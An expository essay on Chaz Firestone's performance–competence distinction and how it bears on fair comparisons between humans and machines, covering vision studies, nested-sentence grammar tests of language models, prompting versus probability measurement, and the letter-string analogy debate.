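# Chaz Firestone's performance–competence distinction and the evaluation of language models

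## Firestone's argument for fair comparisons between humans and machines

Cognitive scientists distinguish a system's *competence*, the internal knowledge or capacity that explains what it can do under ideal conditions, from its *performance*, what it actually does in a test. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), and psychologists rely on it when they compare adults with infants, or people with other animals. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the cognitive scientist Chaz Firestone argued that researchers who compare people with machines need the distinction just as much and had almost entirely neglected it.

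Most of the machines in Firestone's article are image classifiers, neural networks that receive a picture and return a label such as "school bus". Researchers have since applied the argument to language models, the networks behind chatbots, which learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word. In both cases, when a machine fails a test that people pass, researchers have to decide whether it lacks the ability or whether the test kept it from showing that ability.

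### What a failure can mean

People often make errors despite having the relevant knowledge. A native speaker of English may say "I swimmed yesterday" and still know the past tense of "swim". The same speaker easily follows "The dog who bit the cat barked" but gets lost in "the dog who bit the cat that Jay's son Ross fed barked". Firestone, following Chomsky, holds that the speaker's knowledge of grammar covers the longer sentence, but their working memory runs out. Limited memory is a *performance constraint*, a limit that keeps a system from showing what it knows. By contrast, an English speaker who never learned Mandarin fails to understand it because they lack the knowledge.

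A lapse in performance and a gap in knowledge can look identical, so psychologists change the test to tell them apart. Babies who drop their favourite toys might not know that unsupported objects fall, or they might only have poor control of their hands. Needham and Baillargeon (1993) used a test that did not depend on hand control. They showed infants of four and a half months puppet shows in which an object either rested on a surface or floated with nothing beneath it, and the infants looked longer at the floating object. Firestone interprets the longer looks as surprise, and so as evidence that the infants knew unsupported objects fall, which their toy-dropping had concealed.

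Changing the test can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees that grow up around English speakers do not learn to speak English, but they have the wrong vocal tract for it. Terrace and colleagues (1979) therefore taught American Sign Language to a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, in a human household with children. Nim picked up some signs and short phrases but never acquired the syntax that lets signers put one clause inside another. Because signing does not require speech, this failure is much stronger evidence that chimpanzees lack the competence for language than their failure to speak English. Firestone calls such comparisons *species-fair* because they equate or accommodate the different performance constraints of two kinds of mind.

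Inferring competence from behaviour can go wrong in two ways. An observer may see a machine succeed and infer a competence it lacks, when it reached the right answer by some other route ("performance without competence"). Or an observer may see a machine fail and infer that it lacks a competence, when only the conditions of the test prevented it from succeeding ("competence without performance"). Firestone concentrates on failures because critics of benchmarks had long warned about misleading successes, while hardly anyone who compared humans with machines discussed misleading failures. Researchers also gave failures a lot of weight. Some networks resemble the visual system in their internal activity, yet call an overturned school bus a snowplow, and many researchers took such errors as proof that the resemblance was shallow. Meanwhile, they often compared machines with people at their best,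 a bias that the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls "anthropofabulation".

### Three ways to make a comparison fair

Firestone draws three principles from experiments that had already changed the interpretation of some differences between humans and machines: limit machines like humans, limit humans like machines, and align the task to each species.

The case for limiting machines comes from adversarial examples, images that someone has altered, often invisibly, so that a classifier gives them an absurd label, such as "power drill" for an orange. One group of researchers called this "an astonishing difference in the information processing of humans and machines". But a classifier receives the digital file itself, whereas a person sees the image on a screen, through an eye that is sharp only at the centre of its gaze. Some alterations are too small for an ordinary display to show, so they never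 reach the person. Elsayed and colleagues (2018) put a model of the retina in front of standard classifiers and looked for alterations that still fooled several of them. Firestone reports that the alterations that did so also worked on people. To make these networks label a cat as a dog, an alteration had to add visibly doglike features, and people who got only a brief look at the picture also called it a dog. The brief exposure meant that the experiment limited the people too, and Firestone grants that eyesight will not explain every attack that people resist. Still, nobody had programmed human answers into the networks, and limiting their input was enough to shrink a difference that others had attributed to much deeper stages of processing.

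Zhou and Firestone (2019) instead limited people's answers. They used noise images, which look meaningless to people but which classifiers confidently label as a "crossword puzzle" or an "armadillo". A person can describe such an image as black and white bars on a swirling background. AlexNet, an early image classifier, must choose from the labels of ImageNet, the collection of photographs on which it was trained, so it cannot answer "looks like a crossword puzzle but isn't one". Zhou and Firestone restricted people in the same way, asking them to choose between the machine's label and one or more random labels. People picked the machine's label more often than chance. This is a modest standard, because even a faint resemblance to a crossword makes "crossword puzzle" a better choice than "bagel". Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception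 in humans and machines*, cite work by Dujmović and colleagues (2020) in which the choice of images and labels strongly affected whether people and machines seemed to agree.

A fair comparison sometimes requires different conditions for each subject. Psychologists who study reward give water to rodents, stickers to children and money to adults, because each group values different things. The same applies when testing how much of a picture people and machines need to recognise an object. Ullman and colleagues (2016) cropped photographs step by step until people could no longer name the object. Human accuracy dropped sharply at a critical size, by 0.71 on average between the smallest recognisable crop and the next one down. Machine accuracy on the same crops dropped by only 0.14, and Ullman and colleagues concluded that human vision uses features and processes that the machines lacked. But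 those crops had been selected using people's responses. Funke and colleagues, whose work Firestone knew as a preprint, selected crops using a network's responses instead, and the network's average drop was 0.99. Their procedure builds in some drop, because it stops when every smaller crop falls below 50 per cent, but it does not guarantee one that large. They also used a newer network than Ullman and colleagues could have tested, so the crops were not the only difference between the studies. The claim that only people show a sharp drop no longer holds, although people and the network still rely on different patches of the image.

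Firestone does not require every study to apply all three principles, but he thinks anyone who infers a deep difference from a machine's failure should either run the more accommodating test or explain why the constraints do not matter. Brain-Score, which rates networks by their behavioural and neural similarity to humans, has no such step. A small child would almost certainly do badly on its behavioural part, despite having a human brain.

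### The failure that Firestone accepted

A method that interpreted every machine failure as a hidden success would be worthless, so Firestone ends with a case of real failure, in which the task was to judge whether two shapes in an image are the same or different. Matthew Ricci, who worked on the problem, told Quanta Magazine (2021) that this is the simplest question about an image that does not depend on the image's features. For example, two blue triangles are "same", and so are two red circles.

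In *Not-So-CLEVR*, Kim, Ricci and Serre (2018) trained nine convolutional networks, which pass small filters over a picture in successive layers, on the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test, a set of 23 problems in which simple black outlines either obey or break an abstract rule. The networks learned many of the spatial rules, such as whether one shape lies inside another, but did consistently worse on the same/different rules. In problem 20, the rule is that two shapes must be mirror images of each other across the line midway between them. People learn this rule after about six examples on average, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. Firestone writes that all the networks were at or near chance on same/different judgments. This is stronger than the original finding, because Kim and colleagues report near-chance accuracy for only some of these problems.

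Firestone then checks whether the explanations that had explained away the other differences apply here. Human limits cannot be responsible, because people do better on this task, and weaker eyesight would hardly help a network. The answer format cannot be responsible either, since people and machines choose between the same two labels. The pictures do not seem to favour people, because they are plain outlines that nobody tailored to human vision, and ducklings, pigeons and insects manage similar tasks.

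Kim and colleagues had already tested another possible cause of the difficulty, the loss of fine spatial detail as a network pools neighbouring signals. In a second experiment, they placed two small random patterns on a blank square and varied the size of the square. If lost detail were the cause, more room between the patterns should have helped. Instead, learning got harder as the square grew, and on large squares more than half of the training runs never rose above chance accuracy. When they fed each pattern into a separate channel, the network learned easily at every size. They concluded that ordinary convolutional networks have no way to treat the items in a picture as separate objects.

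Firestone compares these networks to Nim because they failed even after researchers had ruled out the superficial explanations. He allows that another test might still reveal the relation in such architectures.

### What later networks learned

Other networks could do the task before Firestone's article appeared. *Evaluating the progress of deep learning for visual relational concepts* describes work from 2019 that solved problem 20 and three other problems with over 95 per cent accuracy. It used ResNets, which are much deeper convolutional networks, pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on 400,000 puzzle images. Funke and colleagues reached high accuracy on all 23 problems with a pretrained ResNet and 28,000 images. Firestone cites their preprint in a footnote as an inefficient, brute-force solution, and 28,000 is far more than the six examples a person might need. Funke and colleagues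 reply to this sort of comparison that such a person has also had a lifetime of visual experience. Depth matters too. *A brain-inspired object-based attention network for multiobject recognition and visual reasoning* reports that ResNets exceed 99 per cent accuracy on problem 1, while the shallower AlexNet stays at chance.

High accuracy on outlines might come from a trick that works only for outlines. Puebla and Bowers (2022) found something close to this, according to *The role of object-centric representations, guided attention, and external memory* (2023). Convolutional networks that had learned problem 1 tended to misjudge pairs of arrows or lines, which look unlike the training shapes. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, got much better results with vision transformers, a newer design in which any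 part of an image can interact with any other. Their best networks had first learned to match images to captions. After further training on outlines alone, these networks had a median score over five runs of above 95 per cent on handwritten characters, coloured shapes and photographs of objects, though one run in five did much worse. Networks trained on photographs instead performed at chance on outlines, so success depended heavily on the training images.

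Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues, including Thomas Serre from the 2018 study, looked inside such transformers in *Beyond the Doors of Perception* (2024). Early layers encoded each object's shape and colour, and later layers compared the objects. The researchers then inserted the same artificial colour into the internal codes of two different objects to see whether the answer would change to "same". It usually did when they made the artificial value by adding real ones together, but not when they used random values, so the comparison is only partly abstract.

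*Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (Gupta, Rane and colleagues, 2025) bears most directly on Firestone's verdict, because it returns to the architectures of the 2018 study. The researchers used problem 1 and nine variants with other kinds of shape. Ordinary training left the networks near chance on most of these. The researchers then used the same data for meta-learning, in which a copy of the network is trained on a few examples and the algorithm adjusts the original's weights so that such training improves performance on other examples. The six-layer network became almost perfect. When they left one kind of shape out of training and tested the network on it, it still scored around 95 per cent or better on seven of the ten kinds, and above chance on the hardest. They did not test problem 20.

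General-purpose models now handle a related task easily. In *Matching Object or Relation?*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) showed models two scenes with a common pattern, such as small–large–small, and asked which of two other scenes belonged with them. One kept the pattern but used new objects, and the other reused the old objects but broke the pattern. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the pattern every time, though this measures a preference, since neither answer is wrong. On a harder relation, numerical equality, GPT-5.4 fell to 82.5 per cent. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the pattern in 42.5 per cent of trials when it answered directly, and in all of them when prompted to think step by step.

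Firestone was probably right about the nine networks of 2018, since nobody has shown that they had learned the relation but could not express it. The comparison with Nim now looks too strong for their architectures, at least on problem 1 and its variants, because Gupta and colleagues needed only a different training algorithm. Firestone's checks all concerned the test rather than the training, which is a little odd because Firestone elsewhere treats training as part of task alignment. Many networks call a cat with an elephant's skin an elephant, but Geirhos and colleagues (2019) got networks to go by shape by training them on images in which texture was useless. Retraining does seem to create a competence in a particular network rather than reveal one, because it changes the network, whereas a puppet show doesn't change what an infant knows. But this does not justify a conclusion about what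 the architecture can learn.

Firestone's claims concern whether machines process information as people do, which is a narrower topic than the article's title might suggest. In a footnote, Firestone distinguishes this question from whether machines are intelligent or have minds, and from the engineering problem of building humanlike machines. Firestone also leaves open the exact theoretical status of the performance–competence distinction and bases the case on its usefulness with infants and animals. The article hardly mentions language models. It discusses language mainly through Chomsky and Nim, and mentions machine translation and question-answering systems only in passing. But in the same footnote, Firestone presents the argument as also applying to other architectures, training regimes and tasks.

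## Nested sentences: Lampinen's reply to a reported model failure

Firestone's main examples came from vision, but a dispute about grammar soon raised the same problem for language models. It concerned *nested constructions*, also called centre-embedded sentences, which have one clause inside another, as in "The keys that the man holds are red". A reader has to remember "keys" while working through the inner clause to reach its verb, "are". Many linguists consider recursion, the ability to put phrases inside phrases of the same type, a hallmark of human language. A model that failed on such sentences would seem to lack something basic.

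### Worse than a coin toss

Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, tested four sizes of GPT-2, an early language model with the transformer design that chatbots still use. They fed each model the beginning of a sentence and compared the probabilities it gave to two forms of the next verb, such as "holds" and "hold". The model passed if the correct form got the higher probability, so random guessing would fail half the time.

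In the short sentences, such as "The keys that the man holds are red", the inner subject came directly before its verb, and the models made almost no errors on that verb. The long sentences put three words between them, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are red". "Holds" must still agree with "man", but "man" now has a plural noun on either side. On sentences with this plural-singular-plural pattern, all four models gave the incorrect "hold" a higher probability than "holds" more than half the time. They were still above chance on the outer verb, "are", which is further from its subject.

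In the reverse pattern, as in "The key that the men near the cabinet hold is red", GPT-2 did not drop below chance, and the models generally made more errors with singular subjects than with plural ones. A bias towards plural verbs therefore probably explains part of the failure. Lakretz and colleagues nevertheless interpreted it as a shortcoming in recursive processing that transformers shared with older recurrent networks. In the published version of the study, *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?* (2022), they added two English RoBERTa models, which receive all the words of a sentence at once. These fell below chance in both patterns, but the paper's conclusion was milder, describing syntactic processing in transformers as "brittle" compared with that of people.

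The human data came from an earlier experiment that Lakretz had run with other colleagues in Italian, whereas GPT-2 was tested in English. The Italian speakers did only marginally better than chance on the inner verbs of long sentences, and they too found inner verbs harder than outer ones. The difference in language may matter, because the older networks were biased towards the singular in Italian and towards the plural in English. For the 2022 version, Lakretz and colleagues also tested two Italian transformers. These failed even on the outer verbs of short sentences, and the researchers judged them undertrained, so the study did not compare people with a well-trained transformer in the same language.

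### What the participants knew about the test

The AI researcher Andrew Lampinen objected that the people and the models had not taken the same test. As Millière and Rathkopf describe the objection in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (2024), the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models were tested *zero-shot*, with no worked examples or other information about the task.

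The people had received a lot of help. In the Italian experiment, 61 students each judged 540 sentences over two sessions. They knew that some sentences contained errors, and they pressed a key when they spotted one. Each session began with 40 practice trials, and after every answer the students learned whether they had been right. GPT-2 received only the opening words of a sentence. It had been trained to continue text written by people, including their agreement errors, and nothing in the opening words showed that the next word had to be grammatical.

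Lampinen therefore tested Chinchilla, a language model from DeepMind, with *few-shot* prompts, which contain a few worked examples. Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, reports the results for versions with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers that a network adjusts during training). With only two example sentences, the smaller model did at least as well as people, and it did better than them on the more complex nested sentences. The larger model did better than people on almost every nested structure. Both improved significantly with eight examples. Millière and Rathkopf add that the models also handled deeper nesting than the human experiment had included.

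Millière and Rathkopf treat the case as a mismatch in *auxiliary task demands*, difficulties in a test that are unrelated to the ability it is meant to measure. One such difficulty is working out what the experimenter wants, and the instructions had reduced it only for the people. Millière and Rathkopf cite Firestone for the distinction between performance and competence and use the phrase "species-fair comparisons". They do not claim that Lampinen drew on Firestone's article, but his remedy resembles Firestone's advice to align the task to each species.

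Chinchilla is also much larger than GPT-2, whose biggest version has 1.5 billion parameters. Comparing Chinchilla's success with GPT-2's failure therefore doesn't show how much the examples contributed. The improvement from two examples to eight is better evidence that the prompt matters, because the models stayed the same.

### Whether examples orient a model or teach it

Worked examples might show a model that the text consists of carefully written nested sentences, so that it applies grammar it has already learned. Or they might teach it a rule that it lacked. In that case, Lampinen's result would resemble the retraining of image networks, which seems to create an ability rather than reveal one.

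Two sentences are very little to learn grammar from, and they would be useless to a model that did not already distinguish singular from plural nouns and match each to the right verb form. The model's parameters stay fixed while it processes a prompt, so it can use the examples only through what it learned in training. But a model with this knowledge might still pick up a shortcut from the prompt, such as "make the first verb agree with the second noun". This rule gives the right answer for every inner verb in the sentences that Lakretz and colleagues used, without requiring any grasp of how the clauses fit together. It fails with another level of nesting, because the first verb then belongs to the third noun. Chinchilla's success with deeper sentences is therefore evidence against this shortcut, unless the prompts contained equally deep examples.

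According to Lappin, Lampinen instead answered that the prompt with two sentences contained fewer examples and less information than the instructions people had received. I find this a convincing defence of the comparison's fairness.

If examples teach people and models to handle nested sentences, the students had far more teaching than Chinchilla did. Lampinen's result doesn't establish what either knew beforehand, since people may also learn to handle such sentences over 80 practice trials and hundreds of corrected answers. But whether or not the examples teach this, the evidence no longer supports the original contrast, in which people had a recursive ability that transformers lacked.

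When the examples in a prompt leave out the construction under test, it is easier to separate orienting the model to the task from teaching it the construction. A later study used prompts of this kind for doubly nested sentences. The difference between people and models was much larger in that study, this time in the models' favour.

### A test that puts people at a disadvantage

Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, asked people and 31 models the same comprehension questions about seven kinds of difficult sentence. One kind was doubly nested, as in "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat". The question was "Who did the student like?", and the answer is the teacher. People got 32.3 per cent of these questions right. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 scored 98 per cent, but DeepSeek-7B,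 a small model, scored 25 per cent.

None of the worked examples in the prompts was doubly nested, though some had a single nested clause, such as "The doctor that the nurse called checked on the patient yesterday". GPT-5 therefore could not have copied its answers from a pattern in the prompt. Its score fits better with the view that examples orient a strong model to the task than with the view that they teach it the construction.

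The human participants worked under much harder conditions. They saw each word on its own for 0.4 seconds, followed by a blank screen for 0.1 seconds, and could not look back. They then had five seconds to answer, and a late answer counted as wrong. Each person did two practice items and a single test sentence. The models received the whole sentence as text, along with four worked examples, and had no such deadline. GPT-5 also did some reasoning before it answered, because OpenAI's settings let the researchers reduce this but not turn it off.

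This comparison is unfair to people as a test of grammatical knowledge. A transformer can draw directly on every earlier word in its input, while a reader who sees one word at a time has to remember them. Lappin, following Oh and Linzen (2025), attributes the models' advantage on complex sentences to this access. Concluding from the 32.3 per cent that English speakers lack the grammar of nesting would repeat the mistake that Lampinen criticised, with people in place of models. A fairer test would let people reread the sentence without a time limit, or restrict a model's access to earlier words.

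Amouyal and colleagues do not draw that conclusion. They wanted to know which sentences are hard for whom, and they also suspect that memory explains the difference. Their results on garden-path sentences fit this idea. These sentences, such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", lead readers to a wrong interpretation that they then have to discard, but require less memory. GPT-5 averaged only 46.8 per cent on them at its lower reasoning setting.

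Letting models reason, by writing out intermediate steps before they answer, had mixed effects. DeepSeek-7B's score on doubly nested sentences rose from 25 to 86 per cent, about the same as its score without reasoning on control sentences that expressed the same events without the nesting (85 per cent). But its scores on all six other kinds of sentence fell by between 12 and 30 points. The smaller Qwen-0.6B got worse on doubly nested sentences as well, by 27 points. Amouyal and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps only when the underlying model is strong enough. They ran each model only once with reasoning, on about 40 sentences of each kind, so the smaller changes may be noise.

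A rise of 61 points is too large to dismiss in this way. The researchers did not retrain DeepSeek-7B between the two conditions, so its score of 25 per cent underestimated what it could already do. The rise also counts against the claim in *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) that there is no reason to expect more time or working memory to change how models handle nested sentences.

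### Structure or plausibility

A high score does not show how a model reached its answers. In "The cat that the dog chased meowed", a model could guess who chased whom because dogs usually chase cats. Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, tried to distinguish such guesses from analysis of sentence structure. They built 360 nested sentences at six depths, half plausible and half implausible, and wrote 9,720 questions about them. To make the implausible sentences, they gave each noun a verb that belonged to another, as in "The horse that the elephant neighed at trumpeted". Both halves had the same structure, so they reasoned that a model relying on structure alone should do equally well on both.

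Madhusudan and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, first without extended reasoning. Accuracy fell from about 80 per cent at the first depth to between 24 and 52 per cent at the sixth. Plausibility made little difference at the first two depths, but from the third onwards the models did better on plausible sentences. Across all combinations of depth and question type, they report median gaps of 26.8 points for Claude, 22.6 for Gemini and 14.6 for DeepSeek. These medians are hard to reconcile with the average scores, because Claude's average accuracy on plausible sentences was at most about 13 points above its accuracy on implausible ones at any depth.

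The gap was concentrated in the simplest questions, about who did what to whom. At the sixth depth, Claude answered 80.9 per cent of these correctly for plausible sentences and 43.0 per cent for implausible ones. On the other questions, the difference at that depth was under three percentage points. So Claude was worse at tracking which noun went with which verb than its good score on plausible sentences suggested, and a benchmark with only plausible sentences would not have shown this.

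Some of the low scores reflect auxiliary demands, which are demands of the task other than understanding the sentences. For "The dog that the mailman startled barked", one question asks about the consequence of the dog's involvement. The expected answer is "none", but a sensible reader might well say that the dog barked. The prompt stated rules for such answers but gave no worked examples. At the first depth, Claude got 99.2 per cent of the who-did-what questions right on plausible sentences, but only 44.5 per cent of the questions about causes and consequences. It probably struggled with the answer rules, since it had little trouble with the sentences. Another question asked the models to count the entities in a sentence about a lawyer, a judge and a mayor, in which the lawyer "prepared his case". They answered four, counting the case, and the researchers marked this wrong because they expected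 three. These demands lower scores on both plausible and implausible sentences, however, so they do not readily explain why the implausible ones were harder.

The swapped verbs might explain some of the gap. They include unusual words and phrases, such as "echolocated" and "blared the siren at", and a string like "pedaled past whistled at taxied" is hard to divide into phrases even for a reader who understands the structure. Madhusudan and colleagues reply that familiar word combinations are part of what makes a sentence plausible, so they could not vary one without the other. This is reasonable, but it means the gap measures more than a preference for likely events.

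They also compared the models with people, in a pilot with 24 volunteers and sentences nested up to four levels deep. On plausible sentences, people scored 83, 67, 39 and 72 per cent from the first level to the fourth. Plausibility helped them at the second and fourth levels and hurt them at the third. The researchers contrast this with the steady pattern in the models. But each score comes from 18 answers to one sentence, so the variation may reflect the particular sentences. The pilot therefore cannot show that people depend on plausibility less than models do.

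Reasoning changed the models' results considerably. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to the who-did-what questions at the sixth depth.

| Model | Reasoning | Plausible | Implausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Off | 80.9 | 43.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | On | 94.6 | 91.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Off | 54.6 | 32.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | On | 79.1 | 69.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Off | 45.6 | 20.1 |
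| DeepSeek-R1 | On | 89.5 | 68.8 |

Claude's gap almost disappeared, which suggests that it could work out the structure of these sentences but often failed to when it had to answer at once. Gemini's gap halved. DeepSeek's narrowed only from 25.5 to 20.7 points, and this improvement is harder to interpret because R1 is a separately trained model, not V3 with more time to reason. Reasoning did not always help. At the first depth, it lowered Gemini's score on the who-did-what questions for plausible sentences from 97.2 to 80.0 per cent, and on one deeper, implausible sentence, Gemini gave no answer when asked who had read rights to the mailman.

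## The case that test failures can hide what a model knows

DeepSeek-7B did better on doubly nested sentences when it could reason before answering. This result illustrates an argument that researchers now make about language models in general. A test score depends on the ability being studied and on whatever else the test requires, such as understanding the question and answering in the right format. If a model fails, then succeeds when researchers ease only those other requirements, it already had the ability when it failed. A single failed test is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability until someone has checked that the other requirements did not cause the failure.

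### Asking a model and measuring it

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared two ways of finding out what a model knows about language. For example, English requires "Every child has studied", not "Every child have studied". A *metalinguistic prompt* asks the model for a judgment about the language itself. It might show the model both sentences and ask it to answer "1" or "2" for the one that is better English. A *direct probability measurement* checks, without asking a question, whether the model gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. A language model gives a probability to each possible next word, and multiplying these along a sentence gives the probability of the whole sentence.

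To answer the prompt, the model has to do more than judge verb agreement. It also has to interpret the question and connect its preference to a numeral. A wrong answer could come from these added tasks or from not knowing the agreement rule. Critics had still drawn strong conclusions from such answers. Dentella and colleagues (2023), for example, asked GPT-3 to judge sentences with unusual constructions and concluded that it lacked understanding even of common words.

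Hu and Levy tested six models: three sizes of Flan-T5, from 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and three versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. In four experiments, the models had to predict the last word of a sentence, choose the more plausible of two words (whether "The archer released the" should end with "arrow" or "interview"), judge whether a single sentence was good English, and choose the better of two sentences. Each experiment compared the direct measurement with three differently worded prompts. The models nearly always scored best on the direct measurement. One exception was the smallest Flan-T5, which predicted last words better when it received an instruction.

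The single-sentence experiment was a little uneven, because the direct measurement compared two sentences while the prompts made the model judge each one alone. Showing both sentences in the prompt raised the accuracy of every model that was above chance. Direct measurement still generally did better, so the uneven design does not fully explain its advantage.

Hu and Levy cite Firestone and Lampinen for the view that fair comparisons require careful control of the test conditions. They cite the linguist Roni Katzir for the opposing view, that a language model's failures reflect its competence directly. They propose that, if the distinction applies to language models at all, a model's competence is the information in the probabilities it gives to sentences, and its performance is how it responds to prompts.

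The study used only zero-shot prompts, and worked examples might have narrowed the difference. It also left out chat models, because OpenAI did not release their probabilities. But a few clear cases are enough to support its main conclusion, that failing a metalinguistic prompt is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks the knowledge being tested. A model that reliably assigns higher probability to grammatical sentences than to their ungrammatical counterparts has learned something about grammar, even if it answers direct questions about those sentences incorrectly.

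### Smaller models lose more

Young children often fail a complicated version of a task but pass a simple one, while older children pass both. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, looked for the same pattern in models. They cite Firestone on species-fair comparisons but compared models with one another, not with people. They distinguish auxiliary demands from ordinary difficulty. In an arithmetic test, larger numbers make the arithmetic harder, whereas turning the sum into a story adds a demand that is not arithmetic.

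They tested 13 open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, none of which had received further training to follow instructions. For word prediction and grammaticality judgments, they compared direct measurement with metalinguistic prompts. They also tested analogical reasoning, using grids of digits that follow a pattern, and reflective reasoning, using problems that have a tempting wrong answer. In one of these problems, a chair and a coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat, so the coat costs $1.50, not $3. For both kinds of reasoning, the low-demand version compared the probabilities of listed answers, and the high-demand version required the model to produce an answer itself.

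The *demand gap* is the difference between a model's scores on the two versions. For three of the abilities, Hu and Frank measured it in log odds. If *p* is the proportion of correct answers, the log odds are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), and

demand gap = log odds with low demands − log odds with high demands.

Suppose a small model gets 80 per cent right with low demands and 50 per cent with high demands. Its log odds are ln(4) = 1.39 and ln(1) = 0, so its demand gap is 1.39. A large model that gets 95 and 90 per cent has log odds of 2.94 and 2.20, so its gap is about 0.75. Log odds stretch the scale near 100 per cent, where a few points represent a large reduction in errors. A model that gets 99 and 90 per cent would have a gap of 2.40, larger than the small model's, although its scores are only nine points apart. So if the gap shrinks in log odds, that is not just because large models score close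 to 100 per cent.

For word prediction, Hu and Frank measured the gap as the difference in the log probability of the correct word. The gap shrank significantly as model size increased for word prediction, analogical reasoning and grammaticality judgments, though the last result was borderline (*p* = 0.046). For reflective reasoning, it tended to shrink, but not significantly. They also tested one model, OLMo 7B, at ten points during its training, and the gap shrank over training on both tasks they used, analogical reasoning and word prediction. Measured directly, the model predicted words well early on, while its score on the metalinguistic prompt kept rising for much longer.

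Some of these gaps may not conceal any ability. A model with no ability to solve the coat problem still has an even chance of rating the correct answer above the tempting one when those are the only options, but it will hardly ever produce the correct answer unaided. With invented scores of 50 and 1 per cent, its demand gap would be 4.60. Hu and Frank report something similar in the real data, where small models gave slightly more probability to the correct answer than to the tempting one, but much more to odd answers that were neither. The grammar results avoid this problem because both versions offer two options, so a model that chooses at random has no gap. They are better evidence of hidden knowledge, although the effect of model size was weaker there.

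The trend with size also limits how far the argument applies to later models. If metalinguistic prompts lower the scores of larger and better-trained models less, a strong model's failure on a simple grammar question is better evidence that it lacks the knowledge than a weak model's failure would be.

### Competence under ideal conditions

Hu and Levy's proposal does not fit the dispute over nested sentences very well. Lakretz and colleagues measured GPT-2's failure directly from its probabilities, so under this proposal GPT-2 lacked the competence. Lampinen's objection concerned the text that came before the sentence, not a question about it. A definition that covers both kinds of case has to be broader.

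Competence is usually defined in terms of internal knowledge, but critics might object that only people have knowledge in the relevant sense. In the preprint of an article that *Computational Linguistics* published in 2026, Millière and Rathkopf therefore define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A pocket calculator could have competence in this sense.

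*Auxiliary factors* are influences that lower performance but aren't part of the competence being tested. *Auxiliary oversight* is Millière and Rathkopf's term for the assumption that a failure always shows a missing competence. They consider it a form of anthropocentric bias, because psychologists accept that people can fail a test despite having the competence, while researchers who study language models use the performance–competence distinction almost entirely to question successes. They describe three kinds of auxiliary factor.

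Task demands, such as having to answer the question about "has" and "have", are the most familiar reason a model can fail a test of something it knows. Whether a step counts as a demand depends on the system, because a step that people find trivial may be hard for a model.

A model can fail even a clear question if its computation at test time is limited. A transformer that has to answer at once can do only a limited amount of processing, and writing out intermediate steps gives it more. The steps might also help in other ways, so Millière and Rathkopf describe a purer case from Geiping and colleagues (2025), whose model can repeat its internal processing without writing anything. The model had to complete a sentence about someone who made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because something was too big. With the same prompt and parameters, it favoured "jars" after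 a few repetitions and "glow sticks", the correct answer, after more.

Interference between mechanisms occurs when a model has a working method but another process disrupts it. Nanda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. The network developed a general method, but answers memorised earlier in training kept interfering with its performance on new sums until further training removed them. Unlike in the glow stick case, the score improved only after the network itself had changed. Nanda and colleagues found evidence that the method was present before the score improved by examining the network's internals, an approach that Millière and Rathkopf recommend as the most direct way to identify auxiliary factors.

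The phrase "ideal conditions" is the weak point of the definition. Extra time seems fair, but a model with a calculator can multiply large numbers without being good at multiplication. Researchers therefore have to decide which kinds of help reveal an ability and which replace it, a question they disagreed about in their debate over analogies.

### Does a shuffled alphabet test analogy or counting?

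If *a b c d* becomes *a b c e*, what should *i j k l* become? Most people answer *i j k m*, because the last letter moves one step forward. In 2023, the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 outscored the average of 57 students on most types of letter-string problems like this one. They concluded that the model had an emergent ability to reason by analogy.

Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, suspected that GPT-3 was reciting its training data. They gave it and human participants a fictional alphabet that begins *x y l k w*, in which *x y l k* should become *x y l w*. They reasoned that someone who understands the analogy should cope with any alphabet, but GPT-3 did worse.

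In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) ran a larger test with many reordered alphabets and with "alphabets" of symbols. On the simplest problems, people averaged 75 per cent across all alphabets, compared with 49 per cent for GPT-3 and 45 per cent for GPT-4. Human accuracy stayed about the same when the alphabet changed, while the models' accuracy fell sharply. The contrast was weaker on problems with an added complication, such as a reversed sequence, where people scored 36 per cent and GPT-4 scored 27 per cent.

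Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, had already replied to Hodel and West and to an earlier paper by Lewis and Mitchell. They argued that a shuffled alphabet forces a model to count to find each letter's position, and that language models were known to count badly. Citing Hu and Frank, they called for tests that avoid such auxiliary demands. When they let GPT-4 write and run code, it often used code to look up the letters' positions without being told to, and it solved the problems about as well as people did. Without code, it did significantly worse than people.

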